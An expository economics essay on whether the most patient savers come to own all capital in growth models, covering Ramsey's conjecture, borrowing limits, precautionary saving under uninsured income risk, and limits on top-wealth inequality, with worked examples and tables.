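# Economic conditions that prevent patient agents from taking over all wealth

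## When the most patient end up owning everything

People differ in how much they care about the future, and those who care about it more tend to save more. In economists' simplest models of this difference, the agents who discount the future least own all the capital in the very long run. Capital means the buildings, machines and other assets that produce income, and an agent is anyone who earns, spends and saves, whether a person, a family line or a foundation. The result is mathematically secure, but no actual economy fully meets its assumptions. To judge whether patient savers will take over a given economy, one has to know how the result works and which of its assumptions fail there.

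### The discount rate and the interest rate

The discount rate, written ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which an agent marks down future wellbeing. An agent with a ρ of 3% gives wellbeing 23 years from now half the weight of wellbeing today, while an agent with a ρ of 1% gives that half weight to wellbeing about 69 years from now. A patient agent has a low ρ. Some models instead use the discount factor β, which is the weight an agent gives wellbeing next year relative to this year. A ρ of 3% corresponds to a β of about 0.97.

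The interest rate, r, is what a saver earns in a year after deducting wear on the capital. It is easy to confuse with ρ. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) distinguished the two by pointing out that anyone who can borrow and lend at r must value a pound today and 1 + r pounds next year equally, however patient they are, because they can swap one for the other. Their patience instead affects how they spread their spending over time.

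Suppose a family thinks of spending one pound less this year and spending the proceeds next year. It gives up some wellbeing now and gets back 1 + r pounds' worth of it later, marked down by β. If the family has already arranged its spending as well as it can, the loss and the gain must be equal, since otherwise it would shift more money one way or the other. Economists call this condition the Euler equation. Ramsey derived it for continuous time, where it reads

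d u′(c)/dt = −(r − ρ) · u′(c)

Here c is consumption, and u′(c) is marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption. The left side is the rate at which marginal utility changes, so marginal utility falls at the rate r − ρ. An extra pound matters less to people who consume more, so marginal utility falls only when consumption rises. Consumption therefore grows when r is above ρ and shrinks when r is below ρ.

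How fast a family's consumption grows depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where doubling consumption adds the same wellbeing at any starting level, the growth rate is exactly r − ρ, the interest rate minus the rate at which the family discounts the future. At an interest rate of 4%, a family with a ρ of 2% plans for its consumption to grow by 2% a year and double in 35 years, while a family with a ρ of 5% plans for its consumption to shrink by 1% a year and halve in 69 years. Wealth follows the same pattern. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) starts from a model in which an agent adds to its capital only if its discount factor β times the gross return on capital exceeds 1, which is the condition r > ρ in other notation.

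### Why the interest rate sinks to the lowest discount rate

The argument so far separates savers from spenders, but explaining why one saver ends up owning everything also requires an assumption about production. Most models assume diminishing returns to capital. With a given workforce, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, so the interest rate falls as capital accumulates.

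If three families have discount rates of 2%, 4% and 6%, and the interest rate starts at 5%, the 6% family runs down its wealth from the beginning while the other two save. If they save more than the 6% family sells, total capital grows and the interest rate falls. At 4%, the 4% family has no reason to accumulate more, but the 2% family keeps saving, which pushes the rate lower and leads the 4% family to start selling too. The process can stop only when the rate reaches 2%, where the most patient family is content to hold what it has and the other two would rather spend.

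Everyone faces the same interest rate, which cannot match three different discount rates at once. If it is above the lowest of them, someone wants to accumulate more. *Existence of a competitive equilibrium in one sector growth model* (Le Van and Vailakis, 2001) proves that in an economy of this kind, the total capital stock converges to the level it would reach if every agent had the highest discount factor present, so the impatient have no influence on the size of the economy in the long run.

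An interest rate well above the lowest discount rate is not evidence that this process has failed, because the process may have barely started. Ramsey pointed out that a society cannot save much in a short time, so it may take centuries to approach equilibrium. Until then, the existing stock of capital determines the interest rate.

### Ramsey's two classes

Ramsey spent most of his paper on how much a nation should save, and in that setting he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible." He didn't ask what happens when families discount at different rates until the last two pages.

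Ramsey supposed that families live forever, that each has its own constant discount rate and that the amount of labor is fixed. He also set two limits on income: an upper one at which a family reaches the greatest wellbeing it can conceive of, which he called bliss, and a lower one, the subsistence level, below which nobody can survive. He then looked for an equilibrium in which every family's consumption stays constant. By the Euler equation, a family's consumption must rise if its discount rate is below the interest rate r, unless it has already reached bliss, and must fall if its discount rate is above r, unless it is already at the subsistence level. (Ramsey neglected the few families whose discount rate exactly equals r.) In equilibrium, society therefore divides into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level."

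The interest rate decides where the line between the classes falls, and Ramsey showed what pins it down. National income must be just enough to pay for everyone:

national income = m · x₁ + (n − m) · x₂

where n is the number of families, m the number with a discount rate below r, x₁ the bliss income and x₂ the subsistence income. A higher interest rate puts more families in the upper class, and so raises the bill on the right. But a higher interest rate also goes with a smaller capital stock and a smaller national income on the left. In general only one rate makes the two sides meet.

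Ramsey's version differs from the modern one in that his upper class can be large. Thrifty families stop accumulating once they reach bliss, so the interest rate does not have to fall to the lowest discount rate. Later economists dropped the idea of bliss, and without it only the most patient remain in the upper class.

Ramsey also described a steady state without showing that an economy would reach it. Mitra and Sorger (2013) note in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that his argument covers only paths on which consumption and wealth are constant, while economists now use "the Ramsey conjecture" for the stronger claim that the economy reaches such a state in the long run. That claim needed separate proofs, and the results depend on what people may borrow.

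### How the impatient come to consume nothing

Ramsey argued that the improvident fall to subsistence, even though they can still work, because they go into debt. A family that prefers to spend now first uses up its capital and then borrows for as long as anyone will lend. He took the simplest limit on borrowing to be the debt whose interest leaves the borrower just enough to live on.

*An integration of equilibrium theory and turnpike theory* (Bewley, 1982) models a finite number of immortal consumers with complete markets, which means they can sell all their future income today and insure every risk. As Mitra and Sorger summarize the result, every consumer except the most patient consumes nothing after some finite date.

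Suppose a worker earns a wage of 100 a year forever and has logarithmic utility, with an interest rate of 2% and a discount rate of 5%. At 2%, the future wages are worth 5,000 today. With logarithmic utility, the worker spends 5% of total wealth each year, future wages included, so spending starts at 250 and then shrinks by 3% a year. After about thirty years it has fallen to 100, but the debt has reached 3,000 and is still growing, because the worker spends the whole wage and also owes 60 a year in interest. After a century the worker consumes about 12 a year and pays about 95 in interest, which together still exceed the wage, so the worker keeps borrowing a little. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, describe the same end state, in which the most patient household holds all the capital and the labor income of the others goes to service their debt.

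Nobody has cheated this worker, since by the worker's own preferences at the start, the early decades of high spending were worth the century of near-poverty. The worker might well disagree later, and so might descendants, if "the worker" stands for a family whose earlier generations sold the wages of later ones. The outcome also requires lenders who can count on collecting from wages a hundred years away.

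Le Van and Vailakis observe that Bewley's proof that less patient agents end up consuming nothing implicitly assumes bounded marginal utility. If marginal utility instead becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero, as with logarithmic utility, these agents' consumption converges to zero without ever reaching it. The difference hardly matters in practice. Le Van and Vailakis also show that if several agents share the lowest discount rate, each keeps a positive level of consumption, so a group can end up owning everything.

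### Two kinds of takeover

Most confusion about these results comes from conflating two outcomes. In a takeover of capital, the most patient agents come to own all productive assets, though others may still live on wages. In a takeover of consumption, everyone else's share of total consumption falls to zero. Both happen in Bewley's economy. But if nobody is allowed to go into debt, as in a theorem Robert Becker proved in 1980, the impatient lose their capital and keep consuming their wages.

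People who own all of an economy's capital can still consume much less than all of its output. Suppose wages make up 65% of net income and capital income 35%, and the most patient 1% of people own all the capital and earn 1% of the wages. With no net saving, they consume a little under 36% of the total. This is very unequal, but the other 99% still consume more than 64%. Their wages may even have risen, because more capital raises the wage in the production functions these models normally use. A worker who owns nothing in a capital-rich economy can therefore live better than an ancestor who owned a few machines in a poor one. This assumes the economy still needs labor, which automation could change.

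A family's share of total wealth can also fall while its own wealth grows. This can happen under constant returns to capital, where each additional unit of capital adds as much output as the last, so the interest rate stays the same however much people save. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and two families have equal fortunes, no wages and logarithmic utility. If one family has a discount rate of 1%, its wealth grows by 4% a year. If the other has a discount rate of 3%, its wealth grows by 2% a year. After a hundred years, the less patient family is more than seven times as rich as it was, but its share of the two fortunes has dropped from 50% to 12%. Its share keeps falling toward zero even as its wealth grows without limit.

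Under diminishing returns, the interest rate falls toward 1% as capital accumulates. Once it drops below 3%, the less patient family gets poorer in absolute terms too. Even if the patient are forecast to own almost everything, whether anyone else will be badly off depends largely on whether returns to capital and wages hold up, and whether people have already sold their future wages.

### How long it takes

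With logarithmic utility the speed of the process has a simple formula. Each agent spends a fraction ρ of its wealth every year and earns r on all of it, so its wealth grows at r − ρ. If we divide one agent's wealth by another's, the interest rate cancels. The ratio of the two fortunes grows at the difference between their discount rates:

growth rate of (patient wealth ÷ impatient wealth) = ρ of the impatient − ρ of the patient

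Suppose an agent starts with 1% of all wealth and everyone else has a discount rate 2 percentage points higher. The ratio of its wealth to theirs starts at 1 to 99 and grows 2% a year, so the agent owns half of all wealth after ln(99) ÷ 0.02 ≈ 230 years. Going from half to 99% takes about another 230 years.

The table gives the years needed to reach half of all wealth for other starting points.

| Starting share | 1-point advantage | 2-point advantage | 5-point advantage |
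|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 691 | 345 | 138 |
| 1% | 460 | 230 | 92 |
| 10% | 220 | 110 | 44 |

The size of the advantage matters far more than the size of the initial fortune. Starting ten times richer shortens the wait by 115 years at a 2-point advantage, while halving the advantage doubles the wait from any starting point. The formula also holds only if the 2-point gap persists for the whole wait, and 230 years is about nine generations, a very long time for anything about a family to stay the same.

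These figures assume logarithmic utility, the limiting case θ = 1 of a wider family in which marginal utility falls by θ percent when consumption rises by 1%. Ramsey worked out the saving rule for values of θ above 1 and found that a saver with a constant interest rate saves a constant fraction of capital income. Wealth then grows at the rate (r − ρ)/θ. If θ is 2 for everybody, the 230 years become 460.

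If θ differs between agents, the most patient agent may not end up owning everything under constant returns. With an interest rate of 5%, an agent with a ρ of 1% and a θ of 4 grows its wealth by 1% a year, while a less patient agent with a ρ of 2% and a θ of 1 grows its wealth by 3%. Diminishing returns prevent the less patient agent from staying ahead in the long run, because the interest rate eventually falls below 2%, but nothing prevents it in an economy that can grow forever. *Unbounded Growth with Heterogenous Consumers* (2006) shows that, with unbounded growth, the type of consumer that ends up holding all the wealth can even depend on the initial distribution of income.

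The formula also counts the value of future wages as wealth, because complete markets let people sell claims to those wages. It gives the wrong timing when applied only to shares of financial wealth in an economy where most people live on wages they cannot sell.

### What the result takes for granted

Mitra and Sorger make the standard assumptions that households live forever, discount the future at fixed rates, take prices as given and foresee the whole path of wages and interest rates. Their model has no uncertainty. Anyone judging a particular economy can ask whether each of these assumptions holds there.

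Can people borrow against future wages? This decides whether a takeover of capital becomes a takeover of consumption.

The basic model leaves out income risk that people can't insure against. Someone who might lose a job next year has a reason to hold savings, however impatient they are. Capital can also be lost, and Ramsey thought the most serious thing he had neglected was the possibility that wars and earthquakes would destroy what people had accumulated.

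Becker and Boyd trace the strangeness of the result to the assumption that discount rates stay fixed as people get richer or poorer. A consumer with a fixed discount rate who faces a fixed interest rate tries to save or borrow without limit, unless the two rates are exactly equal.

Whether the most patient end up owning everything depends partly on whether owners live forever or have heirs just like them. Ramsey also considered a case in which people care nothing for their heirs and spend all their savings before they die, and the two classes do not appear in it. Andolfatto and Redekop let heirs draw a new level of patience at random, which is enough to keep wealth spread out. New arrivals can also matter. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy that immortal agents keep entering without wealth, and find that it settles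 either into Ramsey's outcome or into one where less patient agents also hold capital. How families divide their estates is part of the same question.

Treating patient agents as price-takers assumes that each is small enough to ignore the effect of its own saving on the interest rate. This assumption is reasonable for one saver among millions, but it gets harder to defend as that saver comes closer to owning everything.

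The baseline assumes that everyone earns the same return and holds correct beliefs about the future. A patient agent therefore cannot be unlucky or choose the wrong investment, so only differences in patience can make fortunes diverge.

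## Check whether people can borrow against future wages

Bewley's outcome depends on lenders who can collect a lifetime of future wages. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, shows that under a strict borrowing constraint, where nobody's wealth may ever fall below zero, impatient agents still lose their capital but keep their wages.

Applying this to an actual economy requires knowing how much people can borrow against future wages alone and how much interest they would pay at that limit.

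### Becker's steady state

Becker keeps the baseline's immortal households, fixed discount rates and perfect foresight. Each household supplies a constant amount of labor, and one has a lower discount rate than all the others. If r is the interest rate, c consumption, w the wage and k the household's wealth, then

yearly change in k = r · k + w − c, where k can never be negative

The last condition changes the Euler equation. A household can always save more, but it can spend more today only while it has assets left to sell. At zero wealth, it may want to bring spending forward but be unable to.

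Like Ramsey, Becker looked for a steady state in which every household's consumption stays constant. The interest rate there cannot be above any household's discount rate, or that household's consumption would grow. It also cannot be below the discount rate of a household that owns capital, because that household would sell some capital to spend more now. So any household that owns capital has a discount rate equal to the interest rate, and no household has a lower one. This means only the most patient household can own capital. Since someone must own the economy's capital, that household owns all of it, and the interest rate equals its discount rate. Everyone else has no wealth and no debt, and consumes exactly their wage.

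The borrowing constraint therefore protects the wages of the impatient, which prevents patient agents from taking over all consumption. It does not protect the capital of the impatient, because they prefer to spend it and a rule against debt does not stop them from spending what they own.

### A worked example

Suppose two households supply equal amounts of labor. Capital earns one third of output, 5% of the capital stock wears out each year, and the lower of the two households' discount rates is 3%. In the steady state, capital must earn 8% a year, 5% to replace what wears out and 3% for its owner. Since 8% of the capital stock equals one third of output, the stock is worth about 4.17 years of output.

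Wages are two thirds of output, so each household earns one third of output in wages. The patient household also receives income equal to 3% of the capital stock, or 0.125 of output. It consumes about 0.46 of output, while the other household, which owns nothing, consumes about 0.33, or 42% of total consumption. The remaining 0.21 of output replaces worn-out capital.

A less patient household can lose fairly little in the long run even if a patient household ends up owning all the capital. Suppose the less patient household's discount rate is 6%. If both households discounted at 6%, capital would have to earn 11%, so the economy would hold less of it. Assuming capital's share of output stays at one third whatever the size of the stock, the wage is 17% higher in the economy with the patient household, but the less patient household no longer receives any capital income. On balance, it consumes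 about 8% less in the long run than it would if both households discounted at 6%, after an earlier period of consuming more than its wage while it spent its savings.

All of this holds even if households earn different wages. A household with twice the labor to sell has a floor twice as high.

### Whether the economy gets there

An economy might never reach a steady state, but Becker and Foias (1987), in *A characterization of Ramsey equilibrium*, proved that every household except the most patient one must run out of capital infinitely many times.

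To see why, suppose an impatient household always held some capital after a certain date. The borrowing constraint would never bind, so its Euler equation would hold exactly. Its marginal utility would then grow faster than the most patient household's, by at least the difference between their discount rates. With diminishing returns, the most patient household's consumption cannot grow without limit, so its marginal utility cannot fall to zero. The impatient household's marginal utility would therefore grow without limit, and its consumption would shrink toward zero. But a household with a steady wage would never choose that, since it could spend the wage. It must therefore run out of capital eventually, and the same argument applies after any later date.

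This result is weaker than it may sound, because a household whose capital keeps falling to zero can rebuild it each time. Mitra and Sorger describe an example by Michael Stern in which the impatient households' capital does not tend toward zero, and one by Becker, Ram Dubey and Tapan Mitra in which the most patient household itself hits zero capital infinitely often. Others have built economies where the most patient household owns everything from some date on, but the capital stock moves in cycles or chaotically.

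All of these examples divide time into periods. Mitra and Sorger instead treat time as continuous, as Ramsey did, and the complications disappear. In their version, the most patient household always owns all the capital from some finite date on, and wages, the interest rate and everyone's consumption converge to Becker's steady state.

Their theorem does not give that date, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose a household is too small to affect the interest rate and has logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 6% and savings worth 6.25 years of wages, which is an equal share of the capital in the example. At an interest rate of 3%, it starts out consuming 83% more than its wage and runs out of savings after 20 years. With a discount rate of 4%, its savings last about 39 years. These times are far shorter than the centuries it takes for total wealth, including future wages, to change hands.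 Savings are a small part of what a worker lives on, so even a mild preference for spending early uses them up.

The borrowing constraint makes the savings last longer. If the 6% household could borrow freely, it would use them up in under six years. Because it cannot, it spends them more slowly so that its consumption falls gradually to the wage. If many households run down their savings at once, capital becomes scarcer and the interest rate rises, which makes them spend their savings more slowly still.

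### Why the timing assumption matters

Ramsey's conjecture depends on whether a model divides time into periods, although it should not. The dependence arises because households in a model with periods decide how much to save only once per period, so the economy's capital can jump from too little to too much before anyone can react.

In continuous time, an economy that starts with less capital than its steady-state level, K*, can never overshoot it. To overshoot, capital would have to rise gradually past K*, peak and come back down, and Mitra and Sorger show that it cannot peak above K*. At such a peak, the interest rate would be below everyone's discount rate, so anyone with capital would be reducing their consumption. Households without capital consume their wage, which rises and falls with the capital stock, so their consumption would not be rising either. Total consumption would therefore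 be falling just as output levelled off. That would leave more output for investment, so capital would still be growing, which contradicts its having peaked.

*Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* (Becker, Borissov and Dubey, 2015) gives a numerical example in which the jumps matter, but the economy is extreme. In this variant, households can borrow against their next two periods of wages. The capital stock alternates between 0.94 and 1.13, and a unit of capital returns eight units of output when the stock is low but only half a unit when it is high. A 20% increase in capital therefore cuts the owners' total income from it from 7.5 to about 0.56. The most patient household gives the next period half the weight of the current one, which at a discount rate of 3% a year would make a period more than 23 years long. With logarithmic utility, the other household must give the next period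 less than 3% of the weight of the current one, since otherwise it would save in periods of high wages to get through the periods of low ones.

Becker and Foias had already shown that such behavior cannot occur in the original model, where borrowing is impossible, if the total income of capital owners rises whenever the capital stock rises. The economy then converges. Becker, Dubey and Mitra later showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that a household owning all the capital and earning its own wage would have a higher income if there were more capital.

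An economy with yearly periods easily meets these conditions if we count the capital that survives the year as part of what owners get back, which the model's algebra allows. In the two-household example, the owner of one unit of capital has 1.03 units after a year: 0.08 in rent and 0.95 in surviving capital. Extra capital would reduce the total owners get back only if a 1% increase in the stock cut the rent per unit by more than about 13%, but in this example it cuts the rent by about two thirds of 1%. The cycles are a gap in the discrete-time theorem, but they give little reason to expect impatient households to keep their capital in an economy where people can revise their savings every month.

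Mitra and Sorger also prove that every equilibrium in continuous time is efficient, meaning that no other path starting from the same capital would give the economy at least as much total consumption at every moment and more at some. This result concerns only total consumption, and impatient agents would still like to trade future wages for consumption today, which the borrowing constraint prevents.

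### How the floor falls as people pledge more of their wages

Becker's ban on all debt and Bewley's complete markets are opposite extremes. Becker, Borissov and Dubey study the cases in between by letting each household borrow up to the present value of its next N periods of wages. In the steady state, the most patient household still owns all the capital, and it also owns everyone else's debts.

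Consider a household that may pledge N years of wages and has borrowed as much as it can. Every year, the wage it has just earned goes entirely to its creditors. But another year's wage, N years away, has just come within the limit, so the household borrows against that one and lives on the loan. Lenders discount the future wage at the steady-state interest rate, which is the most patient household's discount rate. If β is that household's discount factor, then

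consumption of an impatient household = w · β^N

The formula does not include the borrower's own impatience. Someone with a discount rate of 4% ends up in the same position as someone with a discount rate of 20%, although the second gets there sooner.

The table applies the formula to the two-household example, with a lowest discount rate of 3%.

| Years of wages pledged | Largest debt, in years of wages | Consumption as a share of the wage | Share of total consumption |
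|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.6 | 86% | 36% |
| 10 | 8.5 | 74% | 31% |
| 20 | 14.9 | 55% | 23% |
| 30 | 19.6 | 41% | 17% |
| 50 | 25.7 | 23% | 10% |
| 100 | 31.6 | 5% | 2% |

Total consumption is the same in every row because the most patient household's discount rate fixes the capital stock, whatever the debt limit. In the long run, easier credit only moves consumption from the borrowers to the lender. As N grows, the economy approaches Bewley's result, but any finite N leaves the impatient households something to live on. The borrowers also spent the borrowed money earlier, so we can't judge from these figures alone whether easier credit was bad for them.

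Becker and colleagues mention that total consumption could also fall. If inequality makes everyone more impatient, for instance because social unrest makes property less secure, easier credit would leave the economy with less capital and lower output.

Looser borrowing limits also affect whether the economy converges. In an unpublished 2011 paper, Kirill Borissov assumed that firms pay wages before production instead of after, and showed that the capital stock converges. Borissov and Dubey (2015) let households borrow against one period of wages and also found convergence. If households can borrow against two periods of wages, the cycle described above becomes possible, and Becker and colleagues leave open what further assumptions would exclude it.

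### Judging an actual economy

Actual lenders rarely set their limits as a number of years of wages. Fortunately, a simpler formula gives the same answer for any fixed limit on debt:

long-run consumption of an impatient household = wage − interest on the largest debt it can carry

If people can borrow at most two years of wages at 3%, they keep at least 94% of their wage after paying interest. Interest at that rate would take the entire wage only if they owed more than 33 years of wages.

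The relevant measure is how far a household's debts can exceed what it owns. A family that owes 250,000 on a house worth 300,000 has positive wealth and satisfies even Becker's strict rule, because the house secures the loan. Adding up all household debt therefore exaggerates how much of their wages people have sold. A graduate who owes a large student loan and owns nothing does have wealth below zero. Selling a share of future earnings outright has the same effect as debt, so someone who has permanently sold a tenth of their wages has a floor of 90% of those wages.

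The law largely determines how much lenders will risk. If bankruptcy can clear a debt, or if creditors can seize only a small part of a wage, nobody will lend large sums against wages alone. If heirs can refuse a parent's debts, people can pledge only the wages from their own working lives. Pledging all of those wages for forty years would still lower the floor to 31% at an interest rate of 3%. If debts passed from parent to child without limit, the economy would be much closer to Bewley's.

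Lenders also charge more than savers earn. Suppose savers get 3% but an unsecured loan costs 9%. A household with a discount rate of 6% will spend its savings but won't borrow, because the loan rate is higher than its discount rate. It then consumes its wage, as it would if borrowing were forbidden. Only households with discount rates above 9% go into debt, and if they can borrow one year of wages, they end up consuming 91% of their wage and paying the rest in interest. Expensive credit can therefore protect most people's wages about as well as a ban on debt.

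A government can borrow against workers' future wages even when the workers cannot. If it borrows from the most patient household and taxes wages to pay the interest, workers are in effect servicing a debt. In the two-household example, the interest on a public debt equal to one year's output is 3% of output each year. If each household pays half of this through a tax on its wages, the less patient household's consumption falls by 4.5%.

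The floor also depends on the wage. Households in Becker's model can always work and always know what they will earn. Someone too ill to work has no such floor unless others provide one, and automation could lower the floor for everybody.

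## Check whether income risk can be insured

With certain wages, Becker's impatient households have no reason to own anything. Households that cannot insure against losing part of their wages save in case it happens, which economists call precautionary saving. Less patient households therefore own some of the capital, and how much they own depends on how much wage risk affects people's consumption.

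### Why an impatient household keeps a buffer

A household that faces risk does not know what it will consume next year, so its Euler equation uses the average value of a pound next year:

u′(c today) = β · (1 + r) · E[u′(c next year)]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. With logarithmic utility, u′(c) is simply 1/c.

Suppose a household will consume either 90 or 110 next year, with equal probability. An extra pound is worth 11.1% more to it at 90 than at 100, and 9.1% less at 110. On average, a pound next year is therefore worth 1% more than it would be if the household were sure of consuming 100.

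Now suppose the discount rate is 4% and the interest rate is 3%, so β(1 + r) is 0.99. Without risk, this household would plan to cut its consumption by 1% a year. With the risk, the extra 1% exactly offsets its impatience, and it plans to consume the same next year as this year.

With logarithmic utility, a risk of plus or minus σ to next year's consumption offsets a gap of about σ² between the discount rate and the interest rate. A 5% risk offsets a gap of a quarter of a percentage point, and a 20% risk offsets a gap of four points. If marginal utility falls twice as fast as consumption rises (θ = 2), each risk offsets a gap about three times as large.

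The σ in this formula measures risk to consumption, which can be much smaller than risk to wages. If a household with savings loses a tenth of one year's wage, it can spread the loss over the rest of its life. At an interest rate of 3%, it cuts its consumption by about 0.3%. A risk of that size offsets a gap of only a thousandth of a percentage point. Permanent wage cuts are harder to absorb, because savings soften them only to the extent that the household lives on interest instead of wages.

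Suppose the wage rises or falls by 10% each year and every change is permanent. A household whose interest income equals its wage then faces a 5% risk to its consumption, enough to offset a gap of a quarter of a percentage point. If its gap is larger, it runs down its savings, which exposes it to more risk, until the risk offsets the gap. If its gap is smaller, it saves more. The table shows roughly where such a household's savings settle when the interest rate is 3%.

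| Discount rate minus interest rate | Savings, in years of wages |
|---|---|
| 1 point | about 0 |
| 0.75 points | 5 |
| 0.5 points | 14 |
| 0.25 points | 33 |
| 0.1 points | 72 |
| 0.01 points | 300 |

These figures leave out the small reserve people keep against temporary misfortunes, so even households in the top row would hold some wealth. The assumed risk is plausible. In *The distribution of wealth and the marginal propensity to consume*, Carroll, Slacalek and colleagues (2017) use permanent wage shocks whose typical size works out at about 12% a year, though they place their values in the upper part of the range of estimates.

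Wealth in the table rises steeply as the discount rate falls. A household with a discount rate of 4% holds almost no wealth, while one with a rate of 3.25% holds 33 years of wages. Wage risk gives everybody a reason to own capital, but small differences in patience still produce enormous differences in wealth.

### Why the interest rate ends up below the lowest discount rate

Truman Bewley, whose 1982 paper assumed complete markets, also built models in which people cannot insure their incomes. Mark Huggett and S. Rao Aiyagari developed them further. In these models, a very large number of households each face their own income shocks, but there are no economy-wide shocks. Individual households become richer or poorer while the overall distribution of wealth stays the same. Economists call this a stationary distribution.

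The models differ in what people can save in. *Stationary Equilibria of Economies with a Continuum of Heterogeneous Consumers* (Miao, 2002) describes Bewley's model as having neither production nor borrowing, and Huggett's as adding borrowing. In Aiyagari's model, firms rent capital from households, so only his model bears on who owns an economy's capital.

Suppose the interest rate in Aiyagari's model equalled the lowest discount rate, as it does in Becker's steady state. The most patient households would then have a gap of zero, and the savings in the table grow without limit as the gap approaches zero. However rich these households were, their consumption would still carry a little risk, and nothing would offset their wish to save against it. They would try to accumulate infinite capital, which an economy with diminishing returns cannot supply, so the interest rate must be below the lowest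 discount rate.

Miao proves this for economies in which households differ permanently in patience. The proof requires a debt limit that lets everyone pay their interest and still consume something when their wage is at its lowest. The standard utility function ties people's dislike of risk to their willingness to move spending between years. *Continuous-Time Heterogeneous Agent Models with Recursive Utility and Preference for Late Resolution* (Achdou and Tang, 2027) separates the two and still finds that wealth grows without bound as the interest rate approaches the discount rate, so the result does not depend on that function.

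Because the interest rate is below everyone's discount rate, nobody accumulates wealth forever. In Miao's model, each household's wealth stays under some ceiling, and at any given moment some households of every type, including the most patient, are at the debt limit. A run of bad luck can leave a very patient household with nothing, which never happens in Becker's steady state.

How far the interest rate falls depends on how variable and persistent earnings are. In *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* (1993), Aiyagari finds that precautionary saving raises the share of income an economy saves by less than 3 percentage points for moderate and plausible parameter values. In the two-household economy used earlier to illustrate Becker's result, a 3-point increase would lower the interest rate from 3% to about 2%. In the 1994 journal version, Aiyagari adds that the increase could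 reach 7 to 14 points if earnings are variable and persistent enough. In the same two-household economy, that would lower the interest rate to between 1% and slightly below zero.

### How much the patient still own

Wealth can be extremely unequal even when the interest rate is below the lowest discount rate. Miao shows that if patient and impatient households are otherwise alike and equally numerous, the patient own more in total and fewer of them are stuck at the debt limit. Impatient households' wealth has a lower ceiling, and only patient households hold more than that. If few people are patient, a small group can hold very large fortunes while many others hold only small buffers of savings.

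The argument about the interest rate also assumes that the most patient agents face income risk. A foundation funded by its endowment has no wage to lose. If the foundation has the lowest discount rate, for example 3%, the interest rate can settle at 3%, and the foundation then owns whatever capital the workers don't want as a buffer against lost income.

This suggests a test, which is to set the interest rate equal to the most patient agent's discount rate and calculate how much capital everyone else would want to hold. If that amount is less than the capital stock, the patient agent owns the difference.

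In the two-household economy, capital is worth 6.25 years of total wages at an interest rate of 3%. Workers with a discount rate of 4% might hold half a year of wages in reserve for temporary misfortunes. They would then own 8% of the capital and the foundation 92%.

The outcome reverses if the workers are only slightly less patient than the foundation. With a discount rate of 3.5% and the permanent wage risk assumed in the table, they would want savings worth about 14 years of wages, more than twice the capital that exists. Their saving would push the interest rate down to roughly 2.8%, below the foundation's discount rate, and the foundation would sell its capital to the less patient workers. With logarithmic utility, its wealth would take about 300 years to halve.

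So a patient agent that bears no income risk may not take over any capital if enough other people are nearly as patient and are poorly insured against income risk. American data suggest that most workers behave as if they were less patient than that. Carroll and colleagues report that, in surveys from 1998 to 2007, the richest 1% of households held about a third of net wealth, while the bottom 60% held 2% to 3%.

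To try to reproduce these figures, they model households that face temporary and permanent wage shocks, cannot borrow, and die at random after an average working life of 40 years. If all households in the model are equally patient, the top 1% hold roughly 10% of wealth. The model fits the data closely once households have permanently different discount factors, and the required spread is small. Quarterly discount factors ranging from about 0.98 to 0.99 are enough, which corresponds to discount rates between about 4% and 8% a year.

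Carroll and colleagues chose this spread in patience to make the model fit the distribution of wealth, rather than measuring it. They treat it as a stand-in for many other differences between people, including age, optimism, attitudes to risk and returns on savings. If the underlying difference is age, for example, it will not persist for the centuries that a takeover requires.

The model does better at predicting how much of a windfall households spend, which it was not fitted to match. A household with plenty of savings spends only a few cents of an unexpected dollar within a year, but a household close to its minimum buffer spends much more. In the model, the average household spends about 20 cents and the poorer half up to 50. Carroll and colleagues put most estimates from actual windfalls, such as tax rebates, between 20 and 60 cents, while standard models predict only 2 to 4. This is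 good evidence that many households live close to a small buffer, but it does not show whether impatience is the reason.

### Why income risk cannot explain the largest fortunes

Income risk by itself produces far less wealth inequality than exists in reality. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person owns everything. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, Stachurski and Toda (2018) note that Aiyagari's model gives a Gini coefficient of 0.32 for wealth, compared with 0.8 in the data.

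Stachurski and Toda also prove that if people live forever, save only in a riskless asset and have constant discount factors, no adjustment of the wage shocks can make wealth more unequal than income at the very top. Economists describe the top of a distribution by its Pareto exponent, which is lower when the top is more unequal. At an exponent of 1.5, about 35% of the people above any high threshold are also above twice that threshold, compared with about 18% at an exponent of 2.5. Stachurski and Toda cite estimates of about 1.5 for wealth and 2 to 3 for income, so wealth is more unequal at the top than these assumptions allow.

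The proof starts from the result that the interest rate must lie below the discount rate. Rich households then spend more than their interest income, because a large fortune leaves them little risk to guard against and impatience wins. Once a household's wealth is high enough, it obeys

wealth next year ≤ λ · wealth this year + income next year

where λ is some number below 1. If λ is 0.98, half of any windfall is gone after about 34 years. Even a household that earned the highest possible wage every year could never accumulate more than 50 times that wage. Great wealth can therefore come only from great income, and the top of the wealth distribution can be no thicker than the top of the income distribution.

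The theorem still holds if the economy contains several types of household with permanently different discount factors. This is consistent with Carroll and colleagues, who fit the data with such differences, because the households in their model die. If lives are finite, the interest rate can be above the lowest discount rate, so patient households' wealth can grow for as long as they live.

The theorem also puts no limit on the share of wealth that patient agents hold as a group, because it concerns only how the very largest fortunes compare with one another. If a thousand equally patient families own 95% of all capital in roughly equal parts, the top of the distribution is thin by this measure.

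A model can match the top 1%'s share of wealth even without a thick top. In 2003, Ana Castañeda, Javier Díaz-Giménez and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull designed an income process that reproduces key facts about American wealth, but Stachurski and Toda show that the top of the resulting wealth distribution is still thin. Carroll and colleagues object that, to match the data, the model gives the extremely rich an unrealistic chance, about 10%, of a severe and lasting fall in income, which leads them to save a great deal.

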